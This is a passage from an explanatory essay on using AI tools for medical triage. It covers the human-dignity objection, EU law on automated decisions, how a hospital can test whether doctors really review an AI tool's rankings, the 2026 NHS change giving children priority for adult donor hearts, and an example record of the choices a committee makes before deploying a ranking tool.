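One objection to automated triage comes from constitutional law. In the hijacked airliner case, Germany's highest court reasoned that shooting down the plane would treat the passengers as mere objects. Similarly, the objection goes, a patient whom a machine selects for death becomes an entry in a calculation, and respect for human dignity requires another person to make the decision.

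The objection to letting a calculation decide also applies to a doctor who adds up SOFA points and turns away whoever scores highest. The patient is no better off because a human did the sum. But a person can notice that the score is wrong for this patient, explain the decision to the family, and be held responsible for it. These are good reasons to involve someone, provided that person can do more than approve the result.

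European data protection law partly reflects this. It generally gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them significantly. In December 2023, in a case about a German company that calculated credit scores for banks, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score could itself count as an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a hospital could not avoid the rule by having a doctor sign every ranking.

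Approval rates alone cannot show whether doctors are checking an AI tool's rankings. Suppose 2 of every 100 rankings contain a mistake about a patient. A doctor who catches both will approve 98, only two fewer than a doctor who approves everything without checking. A hospital could learn more by running drills in which it adds errors to invented cases and counts how many the staff catch.

Giving doctors more freedom to override the tool is not always better, because some overrides replace the agreed standard with the doctor's own. This happens when a doctor moves a patient up because they seem more deserving. Correcting a wrong blood test result, however, helps the agreed standard work properly. A hospital can let doctors make such corrections but refer judgments about who is more deserving to the people who chose the standard. Those people then remain answerable for the result, even when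 they never meet the patient.

### Children's hearts in Britain

On 2 December 2026, Britain's transplant service announced that from the following week it would offer suitable hearts from adult donors to urgent child patients before adult patients, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). The service expected this to increase children's heart transplants by a third.

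NHS Blood and Transplant's *Fixed-term working group to review the allocation policy of donor hearts* (2025) describes the earlier order. The service offered hearts from brain-dead adult donors first to adults in the two most urgent tiers, then to children in those tiers. Doctors at Great Ormond Street, a London children's hospital, asked for a review.

NHS Blood and Transplant had already reported in 2019 that young patients waited more than two and a half times as long as adults for an urgent heart (*Nearly a quarter of children waiting for an organ transplant*). By 2024, the median wait was 204 days for urgent children and 43 days for urgent adults (Rushton, 2024, *Paediatric Access to Adult Donor Hearts*). Small children accounted for most of this gap. At the two children's centres, the median wait was 239 and 277 days for patients under 7, and 62 and 51 days for those aged 7 to 15.

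The working group also had figures on deaths, from NHS Blood and Transplant's *Wait List Outcomes and Post-Transplant Survival for Paediatric Heart Patients* (2025). The figures cover patients who joined the urgent list between April 2018 and March 2023, and the deaths include patients removed from the list because their condition had deteriorated.

| Within a year of joining the urgent list | All children | Children aged 11 or under | Children over 11 | Adults |
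|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of registrations | 165 | 133 | 32 | 637 |
| Received an urgent transplant | 50% | 46% | 69% | 66% |
| Died | 19% | 23% | 3% | 12% |

Children as a whole died more often than adults, but those over 11 died less often. The 3% is a single death, so the true risk could be much higher. Still, adult hearts are most likely to fit older children, and these figures do not show that those children were in more danger than the adults ahead of them.

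The case for the change therefore depends partly on whether giving adult hearts to teenagers frees children's hearts for smaller children, as the working group hoped. Some small children can also use an adult heart directly. Rushton lists a 6-year-old weighing 13 kg who received one from a 53.5 kg donor.

Adults will probably lose some transplants. In the nine months that Rushton studied, 19 children and 150 adults received hearts, which is about 25 children and 200 adults a year. A one-third increase for children would be about eight more hearts a year. If all eight would otherwise have gone to adults, adults would receive about 4% fewer.

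Data and judgment both contributed to the change. The existing policy was meant to put the sickest first, so the higher death rate among small children was evidence that the service was not meeting its own standard. For teenagers, the change looks more like a new priority for the young, unless enough hearts pass down to smaller children. Survival after a transplant could not decide the matter, because more than 80% of patients in every group lived for at least a year.

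The working group made moral judgments openly. Its members thought the public might want children to come first where the law allowed, and believed using age was lawful if there was a clinical justification. They also rejected as unfair a sequence that would have put urgent children ahead of adults in the highest tier. If the new rules put those children first, the service has changed its position on that point too.

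In September 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) still planned to model the proposed changes, and the forecast of a third more transplants presumably comes from that work. But the service had known of the gap for seven years, and The News International attributes the reform to pressure from children's heart doctors, families and members of parliament. The newer figures strengthened their case, but the biggest change was probably in how long a wait for children the service was prepared to defend.

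### What to record before using a tool

A committee can make its choices easier to challenge by writing them down before a tool ranks any patients. The entries below are for an imaginary intensive care tool that uses the earlier score for survival gain and youth.

| Record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Standard | Save lives, with some priority for younger patients |
| Target | Death from any cause, forecast both with a bed and without one |
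| Time horizon | 90 days, because we want to count patients who have only months to live |
| Weights | 0.7 for survival gain and 0.3 for youth, so one year of age offsets about 0.6 of a percentage point of survival |
| Groups checked | Race, sex, disability, income and language; we compared how often the tool refuses patients a bed would save, and list the gaps that remain |
| Who chose | The regional health board, by nine votes to four after public consultation; the minority's reasons are attached |
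| How to appeal | A second doctor checks disputed facts within an hour; anyone may challenge the standard in writing, and the board replies in public |
| When to review | After six months, or sooner if survival differs from the forecasts by more than five percentage points in any group |
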